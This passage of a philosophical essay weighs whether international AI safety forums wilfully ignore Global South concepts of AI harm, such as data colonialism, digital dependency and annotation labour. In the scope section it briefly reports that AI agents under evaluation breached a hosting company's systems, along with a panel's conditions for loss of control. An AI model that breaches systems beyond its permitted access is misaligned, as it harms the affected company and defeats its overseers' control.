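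Orembo distinguishes model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which depend on the institutions and people around a system. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that excludes informal workers, welfare decisions that nobody can appeal, and machine translation that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A model could pass every frontier test and still cause all of these harms. She argues that safety rules written in rich countries assume working courts, data regulators and a free press, which make companies face consequences for what they disclose.

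Orembo treats reliance on other countries' evidence as a serious problem, so she uses a version of dependency, but the other two concepts don't appear in her article. An assessor who learned all three could still miss much of what she describes, so critics shouldn't present them as the Global South's complete account of AI harm. The network's agreement to test across languages and cultures also addresses part of her complaint, even though it scores "absent" on all three concepts.

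### Whether the concepts were within reach

Material on annotation labour was certainly available to those writing the 2026 edition, because the previous edition covered it. Bengio chaired both editions, and Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, who led the writing in 2025, advised on planning the 2026 edition.

The link between ghost work and colonialism was only slightly harder to find. The term "ghost work" comes from a 2019 book by the American researchers Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri. *Decolonial AI* (2020), in which Mohamed, Png and Isaac set out their idea of algorithmic coloniality, has a section on ghost workers. They grant that the work can bring economic development and flexibility, but call the arrangement "a form of knowledge and labour extraction" and note that many of the workers live in formerly colonised places. The paper was published before all the texts discussed here,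 and anyone who searched for research on ghost work in 2024 had a good chance of finding it.

William Isaac, one of the 2020 paper's three authors, also co-wrote a work on evaluation science that the institutes' network cites in its July guidance. The network therefore already knew work by someone who could have explained the concept, but its members may not have read that paper.

Global South concepts of AI harm could also have entered the 2026 edition through its reviewers. Before publishing it, Bengio's team took comments from civil society groups that included the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi, the Equiano Institute, Rwanda's Certa Foundation and India's Digital Futures Lab. Two African companies, Digital Umuganda and Qhala, commented as industry reviewers. One of the senior advisers, Jane Munga, works on African technology policy at an American think tank. The acknowledgements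 list the reviewers but not what they proposed, so the concepts may have been raised and left out, or never raised.

None of the forums' texts records a submission about data colonialism, digital dependency or annotation labour. The Nairobi workers instead wrote to an American president, the Katiba Institute went to court, and the moderators sued Meta. The condition of availability can still be met, since a forum could have found the concepts in print. But critics have no documented case of a frontier-risk forum rejecting one of these concepts after someone submitted it.

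### The grades, and the limits of counting

| Text | Data colonialism | Digital dependency | Extractive annotation labour | Nearest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Absent | "Digital divide" (1), "development gap" (1) |
| Safety Report, interim edition, 2024 | – | – | Described | "Ghost work", with its harms |
| Safety Report, January 2025 | – | Described | Described | "Ghost work", research divide |
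| Safety Report, February 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | "Data workers" (1), as a stage of production |
| Institutes' network, 2024 to 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | "Human labour" (1), as a cost |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | "Sovereignty" (1), "workforce" (2) |
| UN scientific panel, July 2026 | Absent | Named | Absent | "Dependent on systems they cannot build" |
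| Paris Call, November 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Methods "accessible to countries across different regions" |

The grades for the declarations and the network are based on their full texts. Those for the 2024 and 2025 reports are based on their passages on data work, the research divide and market concentration. A dash for these reports means that the passages were not enough to decide a grade. The grades for the 2026 report are based on its summary, introduction, table of contents and account of how developers build models, and those for the UN panel on its executive summary and headings.

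No text reaches "used" on any of the three concepts. This is reasonably good evidence that the forums did not take them up, but the evidence is stronger for some texts than for others. A declaration of a few pages has to leave out most concepts, so an absence there means little by itself. It means more when the text has a list in which the concept would have fitted easily. The Bletchley signatories named about a dozen issues that need attention, from explainability to data protection, and could have added dependency in a single word.

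A related word can also appear in a passage that doesn't discuss the concept. In the 2026 summary, "reliance" refers to people trusting AI tools too much and losing the habit of thinking critically. In the 2025 passage on ghost work, it refers to AI companies' growing reliance on workers in poorer countries, which is almost the reverse of digital dependency. An automated count would have recorded both as matches.

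A count also cannot distinguish an author who had never heard of data colonialism from one who had read Couldry and Mejias closely and found them unconvincing. Drafts, reviewers' comments and minutes could, but the forums publish few of them.

The change between editions of the *International AI Safety Report* is better evidence than any single count because the comparison is within one series. It rules out the explanation that nobody involved knew about data workers. But it is also consistent with a deliberate decision to concentrate on other risks, a shortage of space, or a belief that the UN panel would take over the subject. The panel's executive summary suggests it has not yet done so.

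## When leaving out or renaming a concept counts as refusing it

If a forum had a good reason to focus on other risks, the charge against it fails on the fifth condition (lack of good reason). Its defenders could say that labour, trade and data ownership lie outside its subject, or that it does cover the harm under another name, such as "AI divide".

### The defence from scope

Severe risks from advanced models matter to poor countries too. An epidemic started with a model's help would spread across borders, and the United Nations panel considers the Global South especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has fewer means of limiting the damage. Some researchers there have chosen to work on these risks. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) mentions the ILINA Program, which runs fellowships for early-career AI safety researchers in Africa, and similar groups in Cape Town and Colombia.

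The risks are also no longer hypothetical. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that AI agents OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. In 2025, Okolo complained that safety discussions gave too much attention to "speculative existential risks", a description that is harder to defend after the breach.

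Attention is also limited. A team with a year to assess cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control can't also study cloud contracts properly, and few of its members will know much labour law. Fricker grants that good inquiry is always selective, and gives the number of hairs on your head at midnight on your next birthday as an example of something nobody needs to know.

Fricker's point shows that a forum with limited attention must leave out a great deal, but not that it has left out the right things. She adds that what people should know depends on their purposes and "broadly ethical obligations". Counting hairs serves no one's purposes, but many of the governments that read risk assessments would find it useful to know how a hospital in Dakar could lose its AI system overnight.

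If the defence is that a concept was out of scope, critics can reply that somebody chose the scope, that the forums present their results as an account of AI safety in general, and that what the forums leave out goes unmeasured.

### Who set the limits

Some bodies leave out a topic because of limits they can't change. The UN General Assembly restricted the scientific panel to non-military uses of AI, and the panel cites that resolution to explain why it doesn't discuss autonomous weapons. It would be unfair to accuse its members of refusing to learn about these weapons.

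The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was less constrained by its mandate. In the foreword, Bengio says the mandate from Bletchley was to produce evidence for critical decisions about general-purpose AI, which could include almost any of its effects. The team chose to narrow the scope because, Bengio argues, careful analysis is especially valuable where so much is uncertain.

That is a reasonable ground for exclusion, but it doesn't apply equally to all three concepts. Digital dependency fits the description of a frontier risk fairly well, since the US government cut off two models in June 2026 because of their capabilities, and users abroad could not have foreseen the order. Annotation labour fits less well, because people also labelled images for much simpler systems. Data colonialism fits worst, since companies can photograph people's irises without using a frontier model.

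A shortage of statistics wouldn't justify leaving out dependency either. Bengio and colleagues cover AI-generated scams and blackmail even though they acknowledge that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

Every inquiry has to choose a scope, and leaving a concept out of it isn't the same as refusing that concept. A cancer researcher who doesn't study malaria, for example, isn't refusing to learn about it. But people who set their own scope can't answer every question about what it covers by citing the scope itself. The 2026 edition kept the effects of AI on jobs, which don't come only from frontier models, but dropped dependency, and it is reasonable to ask why.

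### A narrow study with a general name

The executive summary of the 2026 edition begins by stating that the report concerns the most capable systems and "emerging risks". It later states that "General-purpose AI risks fall into three categories", without that qualification. Bengio's foreword calls the report the most rigorous assessment available of AI's capabilities and risks, and the report's title refers to AI safety, not frontier safety. An official who turned straight to the list of risks could easily take it for a complete one.

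Okolo argues that the dominant idea of AI safety is a Western one presented as general, and cites developers' tests as part of the evidence. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a popular benchmark, has a general name, but Okolo considers it a limited guide to how models perform in non-Western languages and settings. Other benchmarks depend on knowledge of American law, politics and culture. Developers have also used the American bar exam to show what their models can do. Okolo suggests adding exams such as the West African school-leaving certificate and Brazil's national high school exam.

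These tests mostly measure ability rather than safety, and a good bar exam score is evidence about a model's ability. It is misleading only when someone concludes from it that the model can advise a client in Accra. Safety policy involves a similar inference. When António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, he argued that AI stays safe as it moves between countries once they agree on how to test it, measure its risks and assign responsibility. Orembo objects that this assumes they already agree on what safety is. A test can leave out local conditions, provided nobody treats passing it as proof that a system is safe to use in a particular place.

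### Why a safe model can do harm elsewhere

Orembo distinguishes model risks from deployment risks, which depend on the people and institutions around a system. A model that has passed every frontier test can therefore become dangerous when it is deployed in another country, without any change to the model itself.

Her example from the UN panel, the mistranslation of "antibiotics" as "insecticides", happened in Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation also turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon would not reveal this fault. In a hospital with bilingual doctors and good records, someone would probably notice the mistake before it hurt a patient, but this would be much less likely in a clinic that used machine translation because it had no bilingual staff.

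Disclosure rules also depend on the institutions around them, as Orembo points out. Suppose the figures a lender must publish on its AI system show that it rejects nearly all informal workers. Publication may lead to an investigation if the press is free and the regulator has staff. But if the regulator is weak and the applicants have no payslips to prove they could have repaid a loan, the lender can publish the same figures and keep using the system.

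Orembo adds that deployment risks are "systematically under-measured", because countries that can't test imported systems have little evidence of their own. The UN panel describes a similar bias in research on AI's effects, most of which covers rich countries and English-language use. A kind of harm that nobody has counted looks poorly supported next to one that researchers have studied for years, so a forum deciding its scope may leave it out again.

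A defender could accept all this and still say that addressing these harms isn't a frontier-risk forum's job. No safety institute can supply a country with judges, and testing one model for every use in all 54 African countries would never end. Orembo agrees that it is hardly feasible for every country to build a sophisticated testing institution. She proposes a regional one, under the African Union, that would pool expertise and work with the civil society groups that often see these harms first. Her proposal also divides the labour, but she wants international safety benchmarks to include African languages and conditions of use as well, which would require existing bodies to change what they do.

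The line between the two kinds of risk is less sharp than Orembo's article suggests, which partly supports her case. In its account of the Hugging Face breach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. So even loss of control depends partly on where people run a model and how well they guard it.

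The panel had already written in July that evaluators should assess the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. Assessors who treat a company's computer network as part of the risk can't easily dismiss a clinic's language as a different subject. They could say it matters less, but then they would have to compare how serious the two harms are.

Orembo overstates her case by calling everyday deployment risks "existential" because of their "slow violence". Being shut out of credit can ruin a family, but most people who work on frontier risk will take "existential" to mean human extinction and may think she is exaggerating.

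### When a division of labour is fair

Four questions help to distinguish a fair division of labour from neglect:

- Does another body of comparable standing do the work?
- Do the authors say what they have left out and where readers can find it?
- Do they apply their limits evenly?
- Could their findings lead officials to make the omitted harm worse?

"Comparable standing" here means a continuing mandate, enough money for research and an audience among the same officials. A mandate alone isn't enough, because a body may have one and never use it.

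The defence from scope is strongest for annotation labour, because the new platform convention covers much of it. According to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*, the convention can guide policy even in countries that haven't ratified it. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the convention still lacks detailed guidance because delegates ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation.

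The ILO has legal powers that no frontier-risk forum has, and it has used them, so a forum can fairly leave annotators' pay and contracts to it. But a forum can't fairly leave it to the ILO to study how rushed or frightened annotators affect a model's safeguards, since labour negotiators have little reason to study how developers train models.

The defence is weaker for digital dependency. The *International AI Safety Report* is supposed to complement the UN panel's work, but the panel's first thematic brief was about loss of control, which already has its own heading in the report. The subjects the panel has suggested for later briefs include the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work, but not dependency or labour.

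In April, the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, published broader priorities for the panel, which included sharing AI's benefits. For now, the two bodies overlap on loss of control, and neither has set out to measure dependency. But one brief on an urgent incident doesn't establish a pattern, and the panel can still add subjects.

No international body of similar standing seems to be studying data colonialism. Courts and regulators deal with privacy, and the UN panel discusses mass data collection mainly as a threat to privacy, not as a question of who keeps the gains. This gap alone doesn't oblige a frontier-risk forum to take up the subject. Many important questions lack an international body, and a group of experts on biological weapons isn't responsible for all of them. The forum has more responsibility when its own work affects the neglected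 harm.

Dependency passes that last test more clearly than the other two concepts. The 2026 edition has a section on open-weight models in its chapter on managing risk. It contains no policy recommendations, but officials read it to help them make policy, and restricting open-weight models would make users abroad easier to cut off. If one body assesses misuse and another assesses dependency, a minister who reads only one assessment will miss the other problem, even if both assessments are good.

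### The same harm under another name

Other defenders accept that the assessment should include the harm but say it already does. The UN panel uses the terms "AI divide", "concentration" and "capacity", which might describe the same harm as "dependency" without offending anyone.

The test of fit that Clanchy takes from Rachel Fraser covers the inferences hearers draw "to and from" claims containing a concept. Hearers draw inferences to a claim from evidence, such as whatever would lead them to say that a country is dependent. Once they accept the claim, they draw inferences from it, including about what anyone should do. By this standard, a new name is an adequate substitute if it preserves the important inferences in both directions, even if it sounds quite different.

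The closing passage of the panel's section on the AI divide makes a good test case. The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud infrastructure and data pipelines may get access to AI while "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". Readers would probably draw different conclusions from this warning depending on the term they associated with it:

| Term | Evidence for the problem | What would count as progress | Whose conduct is in question |
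|---|---|---|---|
| AI divide | Fewer users, computers and models in some countries | Wider access | Nobody's in particular |
| Capacity | Too few engineers, testers and regulators | Training and investment | The country that lacks them |
| Concentration | A few companies' market shares | More competitors | The largest companies |
| Digital dependency | Others can change the terms or withdraw the service | Alternatives, notice and a right of appeal | Suppliers and their governments |

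These are only estimates. A better test would give officials the same passage under different headings and compare what they recommended.

The panel's suggestions show some of the differences between a divide and dependency. It proposes cheaper access to foreign models and computing credits for local developers. Both would narrow a divide, but they could deepen dependency, because the developers would be building their products on a service that the supplier can withdraw. The panel also recommends open-weight models, partly because their producers can't revoke access. That reason reflects a concern about dependency, so the panel's members plainly understand some of the concept even where the heading is "divide". But none of the remedies in that section would require a supplier or its government to give notice or reasons before cutting a country off.

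"Concentration" comes closer because it draws attention to the companies with power, but it leaves out the relation between countries. Even if ten American cloud companies competed fiercely and the market were no longer concentrated, a single order from the US government could cut off customers in Senegal from all ten.

"AI divide" alone is a poor substitute for "digital dependency", though the panel's explanations restore part of the lost meaning. A shorter text that used only the word "divide" would lose nearly all of it. Renaming a concept amounts to non-uptake when it removes the inferences that the concept's users most wanted others to draw.

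The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group that works in Southeast Asia, objects to the panel's vocabulary for a related reason. In its statement on the preliminary report, it complains that the panel documents how few companies control AI and then calls the result a "divide" that training programmes or literacy campaigns could narrow. It says the panel is frightened of the word "ownership". It also objects that comparing states with one another hides the companies and shareholders who benefit.

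The complaint is partly unfair. The panel recommends local infrastructure, open-weight models and regional safety institutes as well as training, and it asks "who owns the stack", meaning the whole chain from chips to models. But the foundation is right that the panel leaves the question of ownership for further study, while proposing much more definite remedies for the divide.

Replacing "divide" with "ownership" would also treat differences between countries as secondary. The foundation argues that a call centre worker in Manila and a laid-off customer service agent in London have more in common with each other than with the shareholders of the AI company that replaced them. This may be true, but people who use the terms "dependency" or "data colonialism" think the difference between the Philippines and Britain matters a good deal. The panel could not have satisfied everyone by adopting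 a single Southern vocabulary.

A neutral name can help some people learn a concept better than the original name does. A trade official who hears "data colonialism" may assume that the speaker wants to expel foreign companies, and respond by defending them. If the speaker instead asks whether people give up their data on fair terms, the same official may start to consider who gains from those terms.

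### An idea without its authors

When a concept is renamed, people may still draw the same inferences from it but no longer know its history. Davis (2018), in *On Epistemic Appropriation*, describes a two-part injustice that can occur after a dominant group takes up a marginalised group's idea. In "epistemic detachment", the idea enters general use but people lose sight of who developed it. In "epistemic misdirection", the benefits of the detached idea go disproportionately to people who are already powerful.

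One of Davis's examples is "The Enfranchisement of Women", an essay that the *Westminster Review* published in July 1851 under John Stuart Mill's name. Scholars now widely believe that Harriet Taylor Mill wrote all of it. Mill had told the editor in March that he had an article "nearly ready", without mentioning her. Davis doesn't think he was exploiting her, and suggests that the couple doubted whether British readers would value a woman's ideas. Mill later acknowledged her authorship in letters and in a reprint, but she received public recognition only long after her death.

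The essay was influential, and Mill's name probably helped. But hiding the author also hid good evidence for the argument, because readers who doubted that women could reason about politics didn't know that a woman had written the essay.

Appropriation and willful ignorance are nearly opposite faults, since appropriation requires taking up an idea and willful ignorance requires not doing so. A forum accused of ignorance could escape that charge by adopting a Southern idea under a new name without crediting its source, but it would then be open to Davis's charge of appropriation. The UN panel's section on the AI divide uses the word "dependent" without mentioning the Latin American economists who developed the idea of dependency. This isn't clear evidence that the panel detached the idea from its originators, because "dependent" is an ordinary English word and the panel's members may have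 reached the point without reading those economists.

The loss would also have a practical effect, because readers who know only the term "AI divide" would not know that an argument about AI belongs to the dependency tradition. They would have to start the debate again instead of looking up more than 70 years of it, including objections based on the cases of South Korea and Taiwan.

The market for "sovereign AI", in which governments pay for computing power inside their own borders, shows signs of misdirection. The UN panel expects better access to computing and support for regional development to reduce dependency "while opening new markets for suppliers". A complaint about relying on foreign companies may thus become a reason to buy more chips from them. Buying could still be sensible, because a government with its own machines is harder to cut off than one that rents them. Whether the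 benefits go disproportionately to the powerful depends on prices and contracts, which critics would need to examine case by case.

The ILO's platform convention is a more encouraging case. It does not credit workers for their ideas, but legal texts rarely credit anyone. Workers' representatives negotiated the text, an international trade union body asked De Stefano to prepare a draft convention for the talks, and the benefits are meant for workers. The ideas may have become detached from their authors, but there is little sign of misdirection.

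Philosophers of epistemic injustice have the same problem. Davis quotes Rachel McKinnon, who sees a "deep irony" in how the subject became widely known through Fricker's book while a large body of Black feminist work on it went unacknowledged. Critics who use Fricker's terms to criticize the forums could repeat this mistake.

### Neutral wording as the price of agreement

Diplomats can reasonably reply to much of this that governments that disagree about who is to blame for a problem can sometimes agree to work on it, but only if the text blames nobody. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the scientific panel, so they adopted a vague resolution out of "political expediency". Insisting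 on the word "colonialism" might have prevented the panel from being created.

Neutral wording can still create duties. De Stefano points out that the platform convention generally uses "remuneration" for employees' earnings and "payment" for those of the self-employed, although other ILO standards don't make this distinction. The phrase "remuneration or payment" lets governments that disagree about whether platform workers are employees accept the same text. Governments that ratify the convention must still take steps to prevent work-related illness among both groups. By contrast, a declaration that calls for removing "structural barriers" without saying who should remove them creates no enforceable duty.

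The reply also works only for texts that governments negotiate. Governments approved the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, so critics can't treat every omission as the drafters' preference. But governments could not veto Bengio and colleagues' wording, although they nominated advisers. Members of the UN's AI panel are fairly free as well. Governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers, but they designed the AI panel to work without government interference. Oweke reports that Northern governments firmly opposed any channel for government influence, while developing countries wanted a limited one.

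The panel's members do face other pressures. They have to reach broad agreement among 40 people from countries that include the United States, China and Russia, and four of them have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Their mandate also excludes prescribing policy. These pressures justify careful language, but not avoiding a contested term altogether, because the same mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements. Without endorsing either view, they could report that some scholars call the export of personal data a form of colonialism, name a few from the Global South, and add that others reject the comparison.

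## When a refusal is willful, and whose it is

When neither scope nor diplomacy justifies an omission, critics still have to show that someone refused the omitted idea. A report that leaves out annotation labour reads the same whether its editor dismissed the idea, considered and rejected it, or never came across it.

### Four editors

Suppose an association of Kenyan annotators sends ten pages to the team writing a risk report. The annotators argue that their work is extractive, because developers keep the lasting gains while workers and local hospitals bear the lasting injuries. They add that secrecy agreements and rushed quotas keep them from reporting faults in a model's safeguards, and they ask the team to list this among the risks of advanced AI. Now imagine four versions of the team, alike except for the editor in charge:

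- Ingrid has never heard of the concept. The submission form offered only the previous report's headings, so an assistant filed the ten pages under "other" and she never saw them.
- Paul read the submission, followed up its sources and spoke to two of its authors. He concluded that developers can catch most errors by collecting several ratings of each answer, and that the rest is a matter for labour law.
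- Gareth saw the word "extractive" in the title, took the submission for a campaign leaflet and didn't open it.
- Helen read it and thinks the annotators are right. Her terms of reference limit her to what models do after release, and she couldn't get them changed.

All four publish the same text, with no annotators in it.

Gareth dismisses a concept before learning to use it, which is what Pohlhaus describes. The other three don't, because Ingrid had nothing to refuse, Paul learned the concept, and Helen accepts it. But philosophers disagree about what else makes ignorance willful, and about whether people can be blamed for ignorance that isn't willful.

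### Willful and merely motivated ignorance

Freedman (2024), in *Knowing Better*, thinks many philosophers are wrong to use "willful ignorance" and "motivated ignorance" interchangeably. In her sense, ignorance is motivated when people lack true beliefs about an inequality that benefits them, and not knowing spares them from thinking about it. It is willful only if they also suspect the truth and, with some degree of awareness, avoid it. People can be ignorant of a truth because they rejected it, suspended judgement on it, or never considered it. Freedman follows Rik Peels in calling the last kind "deep" ignorance. Deep ignorance can't be willful, because people can't avoid a truth they don't suspect.

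Ingrid's ignorance is deep, but Freedman would still hold her culpable if the facts were "ordinarily and easily knowable" and she benefits from an arrangement that harms others. Freedman's example is the racial wealth gap in the United States, which anyone can look up in 15 minutes. Ingrid could have found the Nairobi wages and the psychiatric findings in an evening.

It is harder to show that Ingrid benefits. Freedman doesn't want to require everyone to know about every injustice, so she ties the duty to know to what each person gains. White South Africans should know how they still profit from apartheid, but their ignorance about Indigenous people in Canada isn't motivated in the same way. If Ingrid works for a developer that buys annotation, her position is similar to that of the white South Africans. If she is a biologist at a public university, she gains about as much from cheap labels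 as anyone who uses a chatbot, which is no particular reason to fault her as an editor.

Her job is a better reason to expect more of her. A building inspector should check for asbestos, though a dinner guest need not, because other people rely on the inspection. Freedman sees her own view as close to that of Sanford Goldberg, who argues that what we ought to know depends on what others are entitled to expect of us. Officials who use a risk report can reasonably expect its editor to have asked how developers make these systems and whose labour they use.

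Freedman is writing about facts, though, and she agrees with Fricker that white ignorance typically doesn't involve a lack of concepts. Ingrid could find the annotators' wages with a search, but she wouldn't learn from it to group wages, secrecy and trauma together as extraction. So Freedman's argument gives us good reason to blame Ingrid for not knowing how annotators work, but weaker reason to blame her for lacking their concept.

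This exposes a weakness in the six conditions, which don't separate failing to learn a concept from refusing to learn it. Ingrid could meet the first five and count as willfully ignorant, although she never knew there was anything to learn. It would be more accurate to call her ignorance culpable at most. Critics shouldn't call a forum's ignorance willful if they can show only that a concept was in print and that the forum didn't use it.

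If Gareth suspected that the annotators might be right, and that reading them would mean rewriting a chapter, Freedman would call his ignorance willful. But perhaps he was sure that the submission was worthless. The philosopher Kevin Lynch argues that people can't be willfully ignorant of something they disbelieve, because disbelieving it is inconsistent with suspecting that it is true. Freedman doesn't see why the two are inconsistent, and jokes that she suspects Lynch may be right but still disbelieves him. Pohlhaus's examples of pre-emptive dismissal don't require suspicion. That suits editors better, because if suspicion were required, Gareth would have a better excuse the more complacent he was.

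Paul counts as ignorant in Freedman's sense only if the annotators are right, since he would then have considered and rejected a truth. Whether he is to blame depends on how he reached his conclusion. Freedman's list of bad practices includes denial, wishful thinking, dogmatism, laziness and picking convenient facts, and Paul seems guilty of none of them.

Helen isn't ignorant, so any wrong she has done is of another kind. She may have done nothing wrong, because someone can accept that a harm is real and still think that another body should report it. On the strictest theory of blame, Gideon Rosen's, people are culpable for what they do in ignorance only if it traces back to an act they knew was wrong. Rosen thinks such acts are rare, or at least very hard to identify. His theory excuses Ingrid and perhaps Gareth, but it exposes Helen most, since it gives her no excuse if she believed it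 was wrong to put her name to the chapter.

Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, sorts theories of blame into two camps. Volitionists say that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. Attributionists say that people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. The four editors fare differently under each view:

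| Editor | Pohlhaus | Freedman | Volitionism | Attributionism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid, who never heard of the concept | No refusal | Not willful, but culpable if the facts were easy to know and she benefits | Not culpable | Culpable if she never asked because she didn't care |
| Paul, who studied and rejected it | No refusal | Culpable only if the annotators are right and he reasoned badly | Not culpable | Not culpable, unless his study was for show |
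| Gareth, who dismissed it unread | Refusal | Willful if he suspected that they might be right | Culpable if he knew he should read submissions | Culpable if he didn't care about annotators |
| Helen, whose scope excludes it | No refusal | Not ignorant | Not ignorant | Not ignorant |

One might feel some sympathy for Ingrid, who also lacks a useful concept. The philosopher Laura Beeby similarly suggested that the man who harassed Carmita Wood might have suffered a hermeneutical injustice. Hänel (2020), in *Who's to Blame?*, replies that his case was a "hermeneutical misfire" and not an injustice to him. In a misfire, someone who isn't marginalised misunderstands an important experience because the common concepts are missing or distorted. Hänel is writing about men who commit sexual violence without recognising it as such, because rape myths have shaped what they notice. She still holds them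 accountable, aiming to change both their behaviour and the society that taught them the myths.

Ingrid's failing is much smaller, but she too is responsible for what happens next. Once someone shows her the misfiled submission, she has a duty to read it, whether or not she was to blame for missing it. Asking her to read it may also work better than accusing her. *Epistemic Injustice: Whose Job Is It to End It?*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, criticises attempts to blame privileged people regardless of whether they knew. It argues that such blame rules out further exchange with them.

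### Signs of a considered rejection

Landström recommends a standard of openness that doesn't require agreement, and Paul met it but Gareth didn't. Since they published the same text, critics can't tell from it who was open, so they need signs of openness that outsiders can check.

The most basic sign that a refusal isn't willful is a stated reason specific enough to be wrong. The annotators learn very little from "outside our scope." If Paul wrote that collecting several ratings catches most of the errors that rushed workers make, the annotators could reply that the same quota rushes all the raters, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

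A considered rejection also addresses the strongest version of the idea. Paul could easily refute the claim that all annotation is slavery, since many people outline pedestrians in photographs without lasting harm. But he would also have to address the moderator who still has PTSD after her contract ends, and the rater who sees a dangerous answer and isn't allowed to report it.

If people who use the concept see the draft and object, the editor should also answer their objections where readers can find the answer. Landström draws on Gadamer to describe two ways hearers fail at this stage. They may explain a speaker's claim away as a symptom of something else, or insist that they know what she means better than she does. Paul would make the first mistake if he put the submission down to anger over a lost contract. He would make the second if he wrote that what annotators really want is higher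 pay, which is easier to miss as a mistake because it sounds sympathetic.

A busy team can't respond to every submission at length, but two or three sentences would often be enough. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes reviewers' comments with its authors' responses, and its 2021 report on the physical science drew more than 78,000 comments. Editors could still write insincere replies, but publishing their reasons would let critics challenge the bad ones.

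These signs are better evidence that an editor's refusal was not willful than that it was. Paul may have left his reasons in a notebook because nobody asked for them. A missing explanation is suspicious mainly when the forum explains its other rejections.

### Whether anyone can refute the charge

Critics who put every disagreement down to ignorance can't lose the argument, because they can say that an editor who disagrees has been kept by his position from seeing that they are right. Pohlhaus's theory makes this move tempting. It implies that much of the evidence for a concept is visible only to people who use it, so a critic can always say that Paul didn't use the concept long enough to see the evidence.

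Under Freedman's definition, all three kinds of ignorance involve failing to believe something true. Calling Paul ignorant therefore assumes that the annotators are right, so it can't be a reason to believe them. Freedman's examples are mostly historical and statistical facts that are in little doubt, but whether a moderator's trauma belongs among the risks of advanced AI is a judgement on which informed people differ. Critics first have to show that the concept fits, using evidence that would persuade someone with no opinion about the editor's motives.

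They also have to accept that some people who disagree with them aren't ignorant. Segura and Waisbord know the literature on data colonialism well and still reject the comparison, and it would be strange to attribute the view of a scholar in Argentina to a dominant position in the North. Paul shouldn't be called willfully ignorant either. If he has to keep studying until he agrees, the objection succeeds. It would be fairer to say that he disagrees with the annotators, rather than that he is ignorant, once he can state their case in a way that they accept as theirs and apply it to new examples much as they would.

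Critics should show Paul the same openness they ask of him. If they attribute his argument to his salary or nationality, they are explaining why he holds it instead of assessing whether it is right, just as he would be if he attributed the submission to a lost contract. His salary may be a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

So the charge is refutable, as long as people like Paul can be cleared of it. It is still hard to prove, because outsiders often can't tell Paul from Gareth. A forum can remove much of that difficulty by publishing its reasons.

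### Whether a forum can refuse

Critics usually accuse a forum rather than an editor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes two objections to blaming groups. Methodological individualists doubt that a group, as distinct from its members, can be a moral agent. Normative individualists think collective blame is unfair. A cyberattack specialist who had no say over the chapter on labour might well agree that it is unfair.

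Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea of group agents in *Group Agency* (2011), partly with a puzzle about voting. Suppose three members of a forum must decide whether to include the annotators' concept in a report. They agree that it belongs there only if it identifies a harm the report would otherwise miss and that harm bears on frontier risk.

| | Does it identify a missed harm? | Does the harm bear on frontier risk? | Include it? |
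|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The members leave the concept out by two votes to one if they vote on the final question, but they include it if they vote on the two earlier questions and draw the conclusion that follows. Their opinions are the same in both cases, and only the procedure differs. List and Pettit conclude that a group that wants consistent views can't always adopt the majority's opinion on each question. Its view on a question may therefore differ from that of most of its members.

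They argue that a group agent can be responsible for a choice if the choice matters morally, the group can understand its options and get evidence about them, and it controls which option it takes. The team behind the *International AI Safety Report* seems to meet all three conditions, since it has a chair, a secretariat, successive editions and discretion over its content. A summit is a harder case because each government controls its own signature on the declaration but not the final text, which makes the summit more like a place where agents bargain than an agent itself. The network of institutes falls in between, because it has a coordinator and a continuing programme but works by agreement among its members.

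An organisation can also keep people ignorant without anyone intending it. In *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting*, Hormio imagines Violet, a shop's buyer who orders thousands of toasters. The toaster company has just switched factories to save money, and the new factory rushes the job and leaves some toasters with loose wires. Hormio doesn't blame Violet, because she relied on what the saleswoman told her and had no way of knowing about the wires. An earlier failure caused her ignorance, and Hormio argues that such a failure can belong to an organisation. Ingrid is in much the same position as Violet. If there was a fault, it lay in the submission form, and the person who copied the old headings into it may not have known what they would exclude.

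Perhaps no individual was at fault. In *Collective culpable ignorance*, de Haan argues that it can be unfair to expect any one person to have avoided her ignorance, but fair to expect the people involved to have avoided it together. Thirty specialists writing about weapons, cyberattacks and model testing can't each be expected to read up on labour in Nairobi, but together they could have asked one person to do it.

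Structural accounts don't require a group agent. According to Erck, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young held that individuals are responsible for joining with others to change the social conditions behind an injustice. On this view, critics could ask everyone involved to help redesign the form without first deciding whose fault it was. This approach suits summits and avoids blaming the cyberattack specialist, but it also gives up the accusation of refusal, because social conditions can't refuse. Landström allows for both approaches, since the structural part of the injustice remains even when individual hearers are open.

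### Rules, consensus and money

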